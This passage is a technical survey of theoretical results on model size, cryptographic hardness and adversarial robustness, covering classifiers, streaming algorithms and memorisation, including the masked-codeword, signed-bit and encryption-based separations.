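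On unaltered inputs, a classifier can read m directly, so a model that contains P is enough. The unmasked m plays the same role as the appended label in the earlier tasks. It also lets the learner find Q, because in every training example the learner can encode m and subtract the result from the masked codeword, which leaves the selected bits of Q.

A robust classifier ignores the unmasked m and instead removes Q(u₂) from the masked codeword, corrects any errors, recovers m and computes the label. This works for any change to at most (1 − R)n/2 symbols, which is the attacker's budget. An efficient learner can do this with a model of α + β bits, and a learner with unlimited time needs only the two seeds, which take 2λ bits. The number of training examples in each guarantee is proportional to the size of the model.

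### Why the perturbation hides the message

The attacker replaces m with random symbols, which uses Rn of the budget. It uses the remaining (1 − 3R)n/2 to replace randomly chosen symbols of the masked codeword with random ones. If n is 1,000, k is 200 and each symbol has 10 bits, the budget is 400 symbols, and the attacker uses 200 on m and 200 on the masked codeword. A classifier with Q can easily correct the 200 errors in the codeword.

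Without the noise, replacing m would not be enough. In a simpler task without the sampler, every input uses all of P and Q. Because the encoding is linear, the label is the sum modulo 2 of certain bits of the codeword. A classifier that has P can add up the masked bits at the same positions. The result differs from the label by the sum of the corresponding bits of Q, which is the same for every input. The model therefore needs to store only one bit about Q, however long Q is.

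Noise prevents this shortcut because it almost certainly changes at least one of the symbols in the sum, which makes the result random. If the sum uses 200 of the 1,000 symbols, the chance that 200 randomly placed errors miss all of them is at most 0.8^200, or about 2^−64.

A model might store something more complicated about Q, so the proof considers every possible sum of codeword bits. A sum that uses at most k symbols is already a coin flip for a random message, because any k symbols of a random Reed–Solomon codeword are uniform and independent. A sum that uses more than k symbols will almost certainly include an error. Cryptographers call a distribution in which every such sum is nearly a coin flip "small-biased". A lemma by Dodis and Smith shows that adding a small-biased string to a string with high min-entropy gives a nearly uniform result. If the model has removed d bits of min-entropy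 from the selected part of Q, no test can distinguish the altered codeword from random symbols with an advantage above

2^(d/2 − 1) × (1 − R)^s,

where s is the number of noisy symbols. In the example, the advantage stays below 2^−40 as long as d is at most about 50, out of the 10,000 bits in the selection.

The printed proof then skips a step. It shows that the altered codeword looks random and concludes that it reveals nothing about the label, which does not follow. If the label depended on only one symbol of the codeword, a small amount of information about Q would let the classifier read that symbol, and the noise would usually miss it, even though the codeword as a whole would still look random. The theorem still holds because almost every choice of P makes the label depend on nearly k symbols or more, however the classifier computes it, so the noise hides the label too. The conclusion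 also holds for the actual task, where P is pseudorandom, because no efficient learner, classifier or attacker can tell such a P from a random one.

The rest of the argument follows the one for P. An efficient learner with a small robust model would give a test for distinguishing a pseudorandom Q from a random one. The test must run the attack, which is easy because the attack consists only of random replacements.

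### The exact bounds

The formal theorems are slightly weaker than the summary. An efficient learner whose model has at most α/2 bits cannot have an error rate below 1/3 on unaltered inputs. For robustness, the limit is cβ/log λ bits, where c is a constant, whereas the summary gives a limit proportional to β. The logarithm appears because the noise provides a fixed number of bits of protection per symbol, while each symbol of Q has about log λ bits. The known robust model has α + β bits, so the true requirement could be anywhere between cβ/log λ and α + β bits. Inputs also have about n log λ bits, not n bits as in the summary.

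The proof allows only a small constant c, at most about 0.044 with symbols of log₂ λ bits and the best choice of R, about 0.175. With λ = 1,000, α = λ² and β = λ⁴, and ignoring smaller terms, a robust model found by an efficient learner needs at least 550 megabytes. A 125-kilobyte model is enough for unaltered inputs, and a 250-byte model would be robust if an efficient learner could find it.

Garg and colleagues suggest that small neural networks may be less accurate than large ones for a similar reason. A good small network may exist but be too hard to find. They use their task to show that this can happen, but they offer no evidence that it does in trained networks. The theorem also covers only inputs and outputs of finite precision.

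### When the attacker has limited time

In the second part of the theorem, limited computing time helps the defender. As with most encryption, a successful attack may exist but be too hard to find.

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that when the n coordinates of an input vary independently, an efficient attacker can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 99% by changing on the order of √n coordinates, or about 100 out of 10,000. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extended such attacks to classifiers with initial error rates as low as one over any polynomial in n.

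Those attacks do not apply when the parts of an input depend on each other in ways that are hard to reproduce. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to create such a dependence. The construction starts with any task and any classifier for it, however vulnerable. For each input x, the data source generates a new pair of keys, signs x with the secret key, and attaches the signature and an error-correcting encoding of the public key. The new classifier labels x as the original would if the signature is valid, and otherwise reports tampering.

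An efficient attacker that changes x cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version. It also cannot substitute a key of its own, because the error-correcting code makes replacing the public key require a larger change than the attacker is allowed. The new classifier's error rate under attack is therefore at most negligibly higher than the old classifier's ordinary error rate. An attacker with unlimited time can change x as it would have without the signature and then forge a new signature, which adds only the length of a signature to the size of the change. To keep signatures very short, the construction needs one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

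The signature only makes small changes to an input detectable. It does not show where the input came from, since anyone can generate a key pair and sign an input with it. Because the keys are new each time, the learner needs no information beyond the training examples, and anyone who can generate inputs for the original task can generate signed ones.

Some systems have to give a label even when they detect tampering, as when a self-driving car encounters a suspicious traffic sign and still has to act. Garg and colleagues therefore define a second task, in which class 1 inputs are messages with n copies of a valid signature and class 0 inputs are messages with n copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature, and its budget is too small to spoil all n copies, so the error rate stays close to zero. An attacker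 with unlimited time can forge one copy in every class 0 input, which raises the error rate to 1/2.

This difference depends on the classifier. A majority rule, which outputs 1 only when most copies are valid, would be robust even against attackers with unlimited time, because they would have to change about n/2 copies, more than the budget allows. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a result about one classifier does not rule out a better one for the same task. They strengthen their first construction by applying it to a task that no efficient learner can solve robustly. In the resulting task, every efficient learner fails against attackers with unlimited time, but there is a classifier that resists efficient attackers.

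Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If anyone can efficiently generate the data and check the size of a change, then limiting attackers' computing time can noticeably help a defender only if some problems in NP are hard on average. To see why, suppose efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than attackers with unlimited time. Someone could then train a classifier, draw an input, and write the search for an adversarial example as a logical formula whose solutions are the successful changes. Combining many such formulas would produce puzzles that almost always have a solution, but that no efficient algorithm can solve more than a negligible fraction of the time. The paper leaves open whether such a gap between attackers exists for natural tasks such as image classification, and whether it would also give one-way functions.

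### A model that only unlimited attackers make necessary

The 2022 paper combines signatures with a hidden string so that the result covers every small model. In a preliminary version, the label is a random bit b, and an input contains b, a signature on b, and the encoded public key. It also contains encodings of a random string v and of b + ⟨v, P⟩. Here P is the hidden string, which has α bits, and ⟨v, P⟩ is the inner product of v and P modulo 2.

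A classifier that has P can compute ⟨v, P⟩ and recover b from the encoded parts, which no attacker within the budget can destroy. A classifier without P must rely on the signed bit. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature on the opposite bit, but it can damage the signed bit, leaving the classifier able to detect the tampering but not to determine the label.

Garg and colleagues encode the bit and its signature with a list-decodable code so that the classifier can recover the label. An ordinary decoder returns the nearest message, while a list decoder returns every message whose codeword is within a given distance. For a Reed–Solomon code of rate R and length n, an efficient list decoder can handle up to (1 − √R)n errors instead of (1 − R)n/2. If R is 0.16, the limit rises from 42% of the symbols to 60%. The list may contain several messages, but the classifier can check their signatures.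 The original bit is always on the list with a valid signature, and an efficient attacker cannot forge one for the opposite bit.

The resulting classifier is correct except with negligible probability against every efficient attacker who changes at most (1 − √R)n symbols. The theorem's summary describes a model with a constant number of parameters, but in the formal version the model has none and the learner uses no training examples, since everything the classifier needs is in its fixed program or the input.

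An attacker with unlimited time can forge a signature on the opposite bit, encode the result, and replace a random half of the original codeword's symbols with those of the forged codeword. This is within the budget because the construction requires R < 1/4, so 1 − √R > 1/2. The altered word is equally consistent with both bits, so the signature no longer helps. If the model has at most α/2 bits, ⟨v, P⟩ also looks like a uniformly random bit, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. The formal theorem gives a lower bound of 1/3 on its error rate. The sampler again keeps inputs much shorter than P.

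The construction needs a small adjustment when n is much smaller than λ. As printed, it generates keys with security parameter λ, but such a key would not fit into an input of n log λ bits if n were λ^0.1. The key fits if the signatures instead use a small power of n as their security parameter. Forging remains infeasible in the theorem's asymptotic sense because n is a power of λ.

### Comparison with the unknown-metric task

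The table below compares the three separations. In it, n is the number of encrypted features for the 2020 task and the number of symbols in a codeword for the 2022 tasks.

| | Unknown metric (2020) | Masked codeword (2022, part 1) | Signed bit (2022, part 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Chosen after training | Hamming distance over symbols | Hamming distance over symbols |
| Attacker | Efficient, with query access | Efficient, needs no queries | Unlimited time |
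| Small model that works | ℓ bits if the metric is known | α bits for unaltered inputs | No stored bits against efficient attackers |
| Limit below which robustness fails | About nℓ/2 bits | cβ/log λ bits | α/2 bits |
| Assumption | Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors | One-way functions | One-way functions, for the small model only |

The 2022 result differs from the earlier one in how the gap in model size relates to input length. In the 2020 task, robustness multiplies model size by about n/2, so a factor of a million takes two million encrypted features. In the masked-codeword task, the designer can increase β without making the inputs noticeably longer. This difference matters more than fixing the metric, because Döttling and colleagues' attack also works under a single Hamming metric with a large enough budget.

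A defender in the 2020 task could try to limit queries to the model, but this does nothing in the masked-codeword task, where the attacker never uses the model.

In both papers, the storage argument is only part of the proof. In the proof by Döttling and colleagues, it is the step that counts keys, and that step relies on key-knowledge security. This guarantee fails for a classifier with unlimited time, which could decrypt the features using only the short public keys.

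In Garg and colleagues' work, the storage argument alone proves the lower bound when the hidden strings are truly random. The bound then needs no cryptographic assumption and applies even to learners and classifiers with unlimited time. In that setting, the masked-codeword task still requires only α bits for ordinary accuracy but at least cβ/log λ bits for robustness. Garg and colleagues use the pseudorandom generator to ensure that a tiny robust model exists but efficient learners cannot find it. The signed-bit task uses a truly random string throughout, so its lower bound holds without any assumption.

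## Is a limit on model size the same as a limit on working memory?

The theorems about small robust classifiers are about limits on the length of the finished model. Other theorems are about limits on the memory a learner uses while reading its training data, or on the memory of an algorithm that must keep answering questions as data arrive. These limits are easy to confuse because the proofs use similar tools.

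The two limits are different. Suppose the label of each input is its inner product modulo 2 with a hidden string of 1,000 bits. The finished model only has to store that string, which takes 125 bytes no matter how many inputs it labels. To find the string, a learner would normally collect about 1,000 examples, each of which gives a linear equation, and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. Storing the equations takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A learner with 2 kilobytes of memory could therefore store the string but not the equations needed to find it this way.

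A task that requires a large model also requires at least enough memory during training to store that model, because the learner has to hold the finished model in memory to output it.

### Memory during training

In parity learning, a learner receives random n-bit strings one at a time, each with its inner product with a hidden n-bit string, and tries to find the hidden string. It cannot return to an example unless it has stored it. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that every method for this task needs either memory that grows as n² or exponentially many examples. Specifically, for any constant c below 1/20, there is a positive constant α such that a learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) examples finds the hidden string with probability at most about 2^(−αn). This holds however much computing time the learner has.

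With exponentially many examples, slightly more than n bits of memory are enough. The learner tries every possible string in turn, testing each one on new examples until it gives a wrong answer. A wrong string fails on half the examples, so the search takes up to about 2^(n+1) examples.

A careful version of Gaussian elimination needs only about n²/4 bits, because it keeps the equations in a form where many entries are known in advance. A learner with 2^(n/4) examples can lower this to about 9n²/64 by first using only examples whose last quarter is all zeros. This trick saves less than half of the memory, even with that many examples.

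Raz's proof begins with learners whose memory always corresponds to a set of equations. For n = 1,000, fix any memory state with 200 independent equations. A new example brings the learner closer to that state only if it is a combination of the learner's current equations and those 200. At most 2^400 of the 2^1,000 possible strings qualify, so the chance is at most 2^−600 per example, and this has to happen 200 times. A learner with few possible memory states is therefore very unlikely to reach any state with 200 equations, and it must pass through one to find the hidden string. The harder part of the proof shows that a learner of this kind can simulate any other learner by using more memory states.

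Raz also turned the theorem into an encryption scheme. Two people share a secret n-bit key. To encrypt one bit, they take a new random n-bit string, which may be public, and use its inner product with the key as a one-bit pad. An attacker who learns many of these strings and pads faces the same problem as the parity learner. If the attacker has less than n²/25 bits of memory, the scheme stays secure for up to exponentially many uses. A key of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, would protect against an attacker with up to 5 gigabytes. In earlier broadcast ciphers, the work of encryption grew at least in proportion to the attacker's memory. In Raz's scheme it grows only with the square root of that memory, but this advantage disappears for messages of n bits or more.

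The scheme is secure only in the streaming version of the bounded-storage model, because an attacker who had enough memory even briefly could solve for the key and then keep only its n bits. The memory limit in the streaming version corresponds to a limit on memory during training, while the one in the traditional version corresponds to a limit on the length of the finished model.

Raz's theorem also assumes that the learner sees each example once, but engineers often train on the same data several times. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), a learner that reads the examples twice still needs at least 2^√n of them, up to a constant in the exponent, if its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5.

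In *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, Brown, Bun and Smith (2022) found a similar effect in tasks more ordinary than learning parity. In one, each input has a group number and a string of bits, and the label is one of those bits, whose position depends on the group. With 1,000 groups and 1,000-bit strings, a classifier needs about 10,000 bits to record the positions. A learner that sees close to the minimum number of examples needs about a million bits of memory, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, because it cannot yet tell which positions matter. Doubling the number of examples halves this lower bound, so extra data help much more than in parity learning. Brown, Bun and Smith suggest that this may be partly why engineers often train a large neural network and then shrink it, but their theorem does not establish this for real networks.

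### An algorithm that answers as data arrive

A streaming algorithm receives items one at a time and must keep an up-to-date answer, such as the number of distinct items so far, without storing every item. Many of these algorithms make random choices and are guaranteed to work only if the stream does not depend on those choices. The guarantee can fail if someone chooses later items after seeing earlier answers.

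Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, use a well-known method for estimating the squared length of a list of numbers as an example. The algorithm gives each position a random sign, +1 or −1, multiplies each entry by its sign, and outputs the square of the sum. This is correct on average for a fixed list. But if an attacker sets two entries to 1 and the rest to 0, the true answer is 2, while the algorithm outputs 4 if the two signs match and 0 if they differ. The attacker can compare every position with the first in this way to learn all the signs, up to an overall reversal. The attacker can then set 100 entries to +1 or −1 to match their signs, and the algorithm will output 10,000 instead of 100. Practical versions average many such estimates, which makes the attack harder but doesn't restore the guarantee.

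Some algorithms can be made robust with little extra memory. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) uses the bounded-storage model to show that this is not always possible.

In this problem, the stream begins with n items, each consisting of a data point and a short key. A series of questions follows. Each question assigns 0 or 1 to every item, and the algorithm must estimate the fraction of the n items that receive a 1. The questions are encrypted. For every possible data point, the stream contains a long random string followed by a single masked bit. The algorithm unmasks the bit by applying a bounded-storage pseudorandom generator, taken from Vadhan's work on broadcast ciphers, to the string and the item's key.

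If the stream is fixed in advance, the algorithm can store a small random sample of the items with their keys and answer each question from the sample. But if the questions depend on earlier answers, an attacker can gradually discover which items are in the sample, then ask a question that assigns 1 to those items and 0 to the rest.

That attack defeats sampling, but the proof has to cover every algorithm with a small memory. Suppose an algorithm with w bits of memory reads n data points, sampled at random from a larger population, where n is a large multiple of w. Afterwards, everything it retains about the points is in those w bits. For a given attacker, with all other random choices fixed, the rest of the exchange can therefore go at most 2^w ways, which is too few for the attacker to tailor its questions closely to the n points. So if the answers are accurate for the sample, they must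 also be accurate for the population, with an extra error of about √(w/n).

The algorithm has no keys for data points outside the sample and too little memory to store the long random strings, so the masks hide the values each question assigns to those points. Steinke and Ullman proved that an algorithm that can evaluate each question only on its own n points cannot accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions about the population. The attacker asks more questions than this, so no algorithm with so little memory can answer them all accurately.

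Earlier proofs of this kind hid the questions with ordinary encryption and covered only efficient algorithms. Kaplan and colleagues used the bounded-storage generator to obtain a lower bound that also holds for algorithms with unlimited computing time. For every w, they give a version of the problem that needs at least w bits of memory when questions depend on earlier answers, but only about (log w)² bits when the stream is fixed. The stream must contain on the order of w⁵ items, or about 10^15 for w = 1,000, ignoring constants. They also give a more natural version in which the order of the items matters less, but its proof relies on ordinary encryption and covers only efficient algorithms.

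For many common streaming problems, robustness takes little extra memory if the stream can only add items. If the stream can also delete them, Woodruff and Zhou report that the most widely used type of algorithm, which stores a fixed set of weighted sums, needs far more memory to be robust. Whether other types need less is an open question.

### Attackers with little memory

The attacker in these results can remember the whole exchange, even though the algorithm cannot. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, a 2026 conference paper by Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, limits the attacker's memory as well. This paper's attacker sees the algorithm's latest answer and can generate new random bits at every step, but it can carry only k bits from one step to the next, where k may be 0.

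An attacker with limited memory has only a limited number of situations to respond to. If the algorithm rounds its answers to 50 possible values and the attacker has 3 bits of memory, there are 8 × 50 = 400 combinations of memory state and answer. In each one, the attacker chooses its next item from a fixed probability distribution, so it could have prepared 400 lists of items in advance. During the exchange, it only decides which list to draw from next. If the order of items does not matter to the problem, the outcome depends only on how many items the attacker takes from each list. An algorithm can run enough independent copies of itself to be correct, with high probability, for every possible outcome.

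The memory this takes grows in proportion to 2^k, so 20 bits of attacker memory increase it by a factor of about a million. Nobody knows whether a polynomial in k would be enough. When k is fixed, the method can estimate the sum of the squares of the item counts in a stream of m additions and deletions using memory that grows only with a power of log m. The best known algorithms that withstand attackers with unlimited memory need about m^0.4 bits. Even an attacker with no memory can produce streams that defeat most of the earlier general methods.

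Limiting the attacker's memory would do little to protect the small classifiers in the encryption and masked-codeword tasks. In the encryption task, the attacker mainly needs to remember which features are sensitive, which takes one bit per feature, or 1.25 kilobytes for 10,000 features. In the masked-codeword task, the attacker makes random replacements and has nothing to remember.

### Models that must keep their training data

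A finished model may have to be large even when no attacker or cryptography is involved. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) identifies simple tasks in which any nearly optimal learner must store a large part of its training data in the model.

In one task, the data come from many groups, each with its own hidden string of d bits. Each example gives a group number and the beginning of that group's string, cut off at a random point, and the classifier must predict the next bit. If there are as many examples as groups, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their group. The learner doesn't know where a future example will be cut off, so it needs to remember almost all the bits it has seen from each of these groups. For one such group with d = 1,000 and no errors in the data, a learner within 1 percentage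 point of the best possible accuracy must keep, on average, about 430 of the roughly 500 bits it sees.

In another task, the classifier must identify which group a d-bit input belongs to. Each group fixes a few of the bits and leaves the rest random. With only one example from a group, the learner cannot tell which bits are fixed, so it has to keep information about the random ones too. Across n examples, the model must contain a number of bits of information about the training data proportional to nd, beyond what a full description of the groups would reveal. The proof again treats the model as a message. It uses no unproved assumption and applies to learners with unlimited computing time.

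These large models are necessary because data are scarce. If the learner knew which bits each group fixes, it could store the positions of a few of those bits for each group. For n = 1,000, d = 1,000,000 and an extra error of 1%, this would take about 41 kilobytes, compared with 125 megabytes for the full training data, ignoring constants. In the masked-codeword task, by contrast, extra data do not help an efficient learner find a smaller robust model.

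Brown and colleagues also trained logistic regression and neural networks on artificial data from the second task. With only query access, an attacker recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of examples that were alone in their group. This supports the theory for these simple classifiers, though the theorem does not guarantee that an attacker can recover the data efficiently. Later work, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), uses the same measure of memorisation and also finds that memorisation can be necessary when a learner has only one relevant example.

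Like the results about robust classifiers, these theorems limit how short the finished model can be, but they concern ordinary accuracy. They show that a task can require a large model for reasons unrelated to attacks, but not that robustness requires a larger model than accuracy does.

### Which results apply to robust classifiers?

*On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues, 2023) proves the streaming result closest to a limit on finished models. In its setting, an algorithm compresses a complete description of a population into a summary, then uses only the summary to answer k questions about population averages. Each question may depend on earlier answers. If one-way functions exist, every efficient algorithm needs a summary at least about as long as √k data points. For a million questions, that is about 1,000 data points, ignoring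 constants.

The proof also resembles the key-counting argument for the encryption task. The population consists of many secret keys, and a summary of s bits can help decrypt messages under only about s/λ of them, where λ is the length of a key. But the summary is used to answer questions about averages, not to label altered inputs, and it fails because the attacker can ask many questions in sequence. The result is therefore an analogy for robust classification and does not give a lower bound on the size of a robust classifier. The other streaming results are more distant analogies, because a classifier that is fixed after training has no running state for an attacker to influence. They would be more relevant if the classifier kept learning from the inputs it labelled.

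Raz's theorem applies to part of the 2022 work by Garg and colleagues. The simplest version of their task is parity learning with a hidden string of α bits. If the string is random, any learner that recovers it needs either memory proportional to α² or exponentially many examples, even though the finished model needs only α bits. The same is true for efficient learners when the string is pseudorandom, because one that recovered it with less memory could distinguish it from a random string. If α is one million, the model takes 125 kilobytes, while training takes at least 5 gigabytes by Raz's bound. This extra memory is needed to learn to label unaltered inputs, so it doesn't measure how much more memory robustness requires.

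## Which assumptions do the results need, and what changes without them?

The lower bounds on model size assume limits on the learner, the classifier and the attacker. Dropping one of these assumptions invalidates some of the bounds but not others. The table covers the encryption task of Döttling and colleagues and the masked-codeword and signed-bit tasks of Garg and colleagues. "Holds" means that small models still fail.

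| Change | Encryption | Masked codeword | Signed bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier can look up data outside the model | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Secrets in the data are short | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learner has unlimited time | Probably fails | Fails | Holds |
| Classifier has unlimited time | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Cryptographic assumption is false | Fails | Holds only if the hidden strings are truly random | Holds |
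| Attacker cannot query the classifier | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Attacker has limited time | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Classifier may reject inputs | Holds | Not proved | Fails |

### What counts as part of the model

A learner that copies all its training data into the model escapes all these bounds, so the theorems have to limit the model's length, and the limit must cover everything the classifier can read about the task. Suppose a classifier for the masked-codeword task has a tiny model but can look up bits of P and Q in a table on another computer. With messages of 200 ten-bit symbols and codewords of 1,000, each input uses only 2,000 bits of P and 10,000 bits of Q, so the classifier would need to fetch 1.5 kilobytes per input, however long the table was. Broadcast ciphers have the same weakness, because an opponent who could replay the broadcast after learning the key would look up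 the right positions.

A classifier that stores past inputs can avoid the limit in a similar way. In the encryption task, every genuine input carries a share of the secret keys, so a classifier could keep collecting shares after training until it had all the keys. It would then be storing as much as the large robust model.

The bounds count bits rather than parameters because a single real number of unlimited precision can store any amount of data. For example, a learner can store the key 10110 by setting a parameter to the binary fraction 0.10110, and a longer key takes more digits. All 10,000 keys in the encryption task would fit into one such parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the 6.25-terabyte limit for that task corresponds to about 3 trillion parameters, and the 550-megabyte limit in the masked-codeword example to 275 million. Another reason Garg and colleagues exclude unlimited precision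 is that an infinitely long input would force them to redefine what an efficient algorithm is.

A model can also be much smaller than its parameter count suggests. Garg and colleagues' definition of size depends on how many different models the learner could produce, so a network with a billion weights counts as a 100-bit model if the learner generates all the weights from a 100-bit seed.

### Does a small robust model exist?

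A task may have no small robust model, or it may have one that no efficient learner can find. These two claims need different proofs, though people often confuse them. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes the second difficulty as finding a good rule "even with the promise that one exists". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction and illustrates it with parity rules. A parity rule on n bits has an n-bit description, but a learner that sees only averages over the data cannot identify it.

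For almost every hidden string in the signed-bit task, every model of at most α/2 bits fails against attackers with unlimited time. This is true even if the learner knows the string and both the learner and the classifier have unlimited time.

In the masked-codeword task, a small robust model exists, but efficient learners cannot find it. The model consists of the two seeds, 2λ bits in total, which an efficient classifier can expand into P and Q. If P and Q were truly random, there would be no seeds, and no small robust model would exist.

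In the encryption task, the learner can start with all the secret keys, so its failure does not come from missing information. The theorem covers only efficient learners, so it does not rule out a small robust model. A learner with unlimited time could probably write a much shorter model than an efficient learner could.

The public key contains only a short hash and a short commitment, and any ℓ-bit string consistent with both works as a secret key. There are very many such strings, and some should have short descriptions, such as a few thousand bits followed by zeros. A learner with unlimited time could search for such a substitute for every key. If each substitute were 10,000 bits long, the substitutes for all 10,000 keys would fit into 12.5 megabytes, and an efficient classifier could use them to decrypt every feature. Short substitutes might not exist for every hash function, but the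 proof cannot rule them out, because it assumes only that they are hard to find. The theorem therefore shows that an efficient learner cannot compress the keys enough, even when it has all of them.

Giving the classifier unlimited time damages the results even more, because the classifier could then break the encryption or find the seeds with almost no help from the model. Blanc and colleagues explain that learning theorists generally require classifiers to be efficient because otherwise the learner could leave all the computation to the classifier, and every family of rules would be efficiently learnable.

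### If the cryptography fails

A proof that small robust models exist but are hard to find always needs an unproved assumption about computing time. If RP equalled NP, then, roughly, randomised algorithms could quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988, as Blanc and colleagues recount, that efficient learners could then fit almost any commonly studied family of rules using close to the minimum number of examples. The possible pairs of seeds in the masked-codeword task form such a family, so an efficient learner would be able to find the right pair.

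Garg and colleagues need one-way functions, which is a stronger assumption than RP differing from NP. Without them, an efficient learner could solve for P and Q as before and then usually invert the generator to recover the seeds. In the signed-bit task, an efficient attacker could forge signatures and would be as dangerous as an unlimited one. The lower bound in that task would still hold, but the small model would no longer resist efficient attackers.

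The encryption task could fail even if the encryption itself remained secure. Suppose someone found a fast way to turn a long secret key into a short substitute. People without the secret key might still be unable to read the encrypted labels, but the learner has the secret keys and could shorten them all, which would make small robust models easy to write. The encryption can rest on either Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors, and this choice gives some protection. A large quantum computer would break Diffie–Hellman, but no known quantum algorithm breaks learning with errors.

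Blanc and colleagues used a weaker assumption to study a related question, how many examples efficient learners need. In their task, each useful example contains the same logical formula with n variables, together with one bit of an error-correcting encoding of the formula's solution. A learner with unlimited time needs only one useful example, because it can solve the formula itself. An efficient learner has to read the solution from the data. If solving such formulas takes exponential time, it needs a number of examples proportional to n. Even the still weaker assumption that RP differs from NP gives a gap between efficient and unlimited learners. The result shows that cryptography is not the only source of gaps between what exists and what efficient learners can find, though it concerns ordinary learning and does not limit model size.

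### What the attacker has to know

In the encryption task, the attacker tests the finished classifier and then chooses a metric that lets it replace the features the classifier relies on. Without those tests, a small model can withstand the attack. In Döttling and colleagues' numerical example, the attacker may change a quarter of the 10,000 features. Suppose the learner stores keys for 101 randomly chosen features and the classifier takes a majority vote among them. An attacker who cannot test the classifier has to guess which features it uses, and the chance of replacing a majority of them is less than one in a million. The model takes up 126 gigabytes, about a twenty-fifth of the corrected limit of 3.1 terabytes.

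Choosing the metric after training therefore helps only an attacker who has learned something about the model. If the attacker can change almost half of the features, a vote among 101 keys becomes unreliable, but the earlier 40-key classifier would still be weakly robust against an attacker who cannot query it.

An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can run it privately instead of sending queries. Hiding the public keys would not help the defender much, because an attacker with genuine inputs of both classes can make test inputs by swapping features between them. The features are encrypted separately, so such a mixture has the same distribution as one the attacker encrypts from scratch.

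In the two tasks from 2022, the attacker needs no information about the model, although in the signed-bit task it does need unlimited time.

### Can a classifier refuse to answer?

A classifier might reject an input that shows signs of tampering instead of guessing its label. Döttling and colleagues define two kinds of robustness, and only the weak kind gives credit for this. It requires the classifier to give a label to genuine inputs of that class more often than to altered inputs of the other class, by a margin of more than γ.

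Suppose a classifier labels 99% of genuine inputs correctly, but when an attacker alters the inputs, it mislabels 20% of them and rejects the rest. Its accuracy on the altered inputs is zero, so it is not strongly robust. However, the 99% and 20% rates are 79 percentage points apart, so this attack does not violate weak robustness for any γ below 0.79. The overview in Döttling and colleagues' appendix counts reliably triggering rejections as a success for the attacker, but the theorem uses the formal definition, which does not.

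Since the lower bound for the encryption task already covers weak robustness, permission to reject doesn't save models below the limit.

In the signed-bit task, by contrast, a classifier that is allowed to reject inputs needs no stored bits. With a code of rate 0.16, any two codewords differ in more than 84% of their symbols, and the attacker can change at most 60%. Even an attacker with unlimited time can therefore damage the codeword that contains the label but cannot turn it into an intact codeword for the opposite label. A classifier that rejects every damaged codeword never gives a wrong label. The lower bound applies because Garg and colleagues count any answer other than the correct label, including a rejection, as an error.

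The masked-codeword task uses the same definition, and there too a classifier that can reject inputs can defeat the attack in the proof with a model below the limit. In the earlier example with 1,000 ten-bit symbols, the model could contain P and a random 0.1% of the bits of Q, which is less than a quarter of what the theorem requires for robustness when P is much shorter than Q. Each input uses 10,000 bits of Q, so the model will contain about ten of them. The classifier can use these to unmask about ten bits of the codeword, then check them against its own encoding of the unmasked message m. All of them match in a genuine input, but after the attack m is random, so each bit matches only half the time. The number of available bits varies from input to input, but on average the classifier catches about 99.3% of the altered inputs.

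An attacker who knew which bits of Q the model contained could evade this check by changing m in a way that left the corresponding bits of the codeword unchanged. But the proof considers only random replacements, so it does not establish a lower bound for classifiers that may reject.

### Do natural data contain long secrets?

All three bounds need secrets that are too long for a small model to store and that the learner cannot compress. The main objection to applying them in practice is that natural data do not hide cryptographic keys. For example, a photograph's pixels do not contain an encrypted copy of its label. Degwekar and colleagues made a similar point about tasks that are hard because computing time is limited.

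Some evidence suggests that natural tasks are easier. Döttling and colleagues note that many natural tasks tolerate a moderate amount of random noise. Randomised smoothing uses this tolerance by adding noise to many copies of an input and returning the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that smoothing can guarantee resistance to changes up to a certain size. The method runs the same classifier many times, so it does not itself make the model larger.

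Noise tolerance can also make a rule easier to learn. Zhao explains a theorem about rules on uniformly random bit strings. If random flips rarely change a rule's label, the rule is close to a sum of terms that each involve only a few bits, and a learner can estimate these terms from averages. For example, if flipping each bit with probability 10% changes the label 1% of the time, terms that involve ten or more bits make up at most about 2.3% of the rule, measured by their squared weights.

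This theorem gives the objection only limited support. The masked-codeword task also tolerates noise, because a classifier with P and Q can correct the errors. The theorem does not cover this task because its inputs contain codewords and so are not uniformly random. Photographs are not uniformly random either. Even where the theorem applies, the resulting model may be huge, since 1,000-bit inputs allow about 3 × 10²¹ terms with fewer than ten bits.

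Garg and colleagues respond to the objection by claiming their result only for some tasks and leaving open whether it holds for real-world problems. They note that most earlier separations in learning theory have the same limitation. Döttling and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic and expect their method to be useful in other settings, though they don't name any.

The reply is fair, but it accepts the objection's main point. Still, the lack of hidden keys in natural data does not prove that small robust models exist for natural tasks. Keys are only one kind of information that a learner cannot compress, and the storage argument applies equally well to a long list of unrelated facts.

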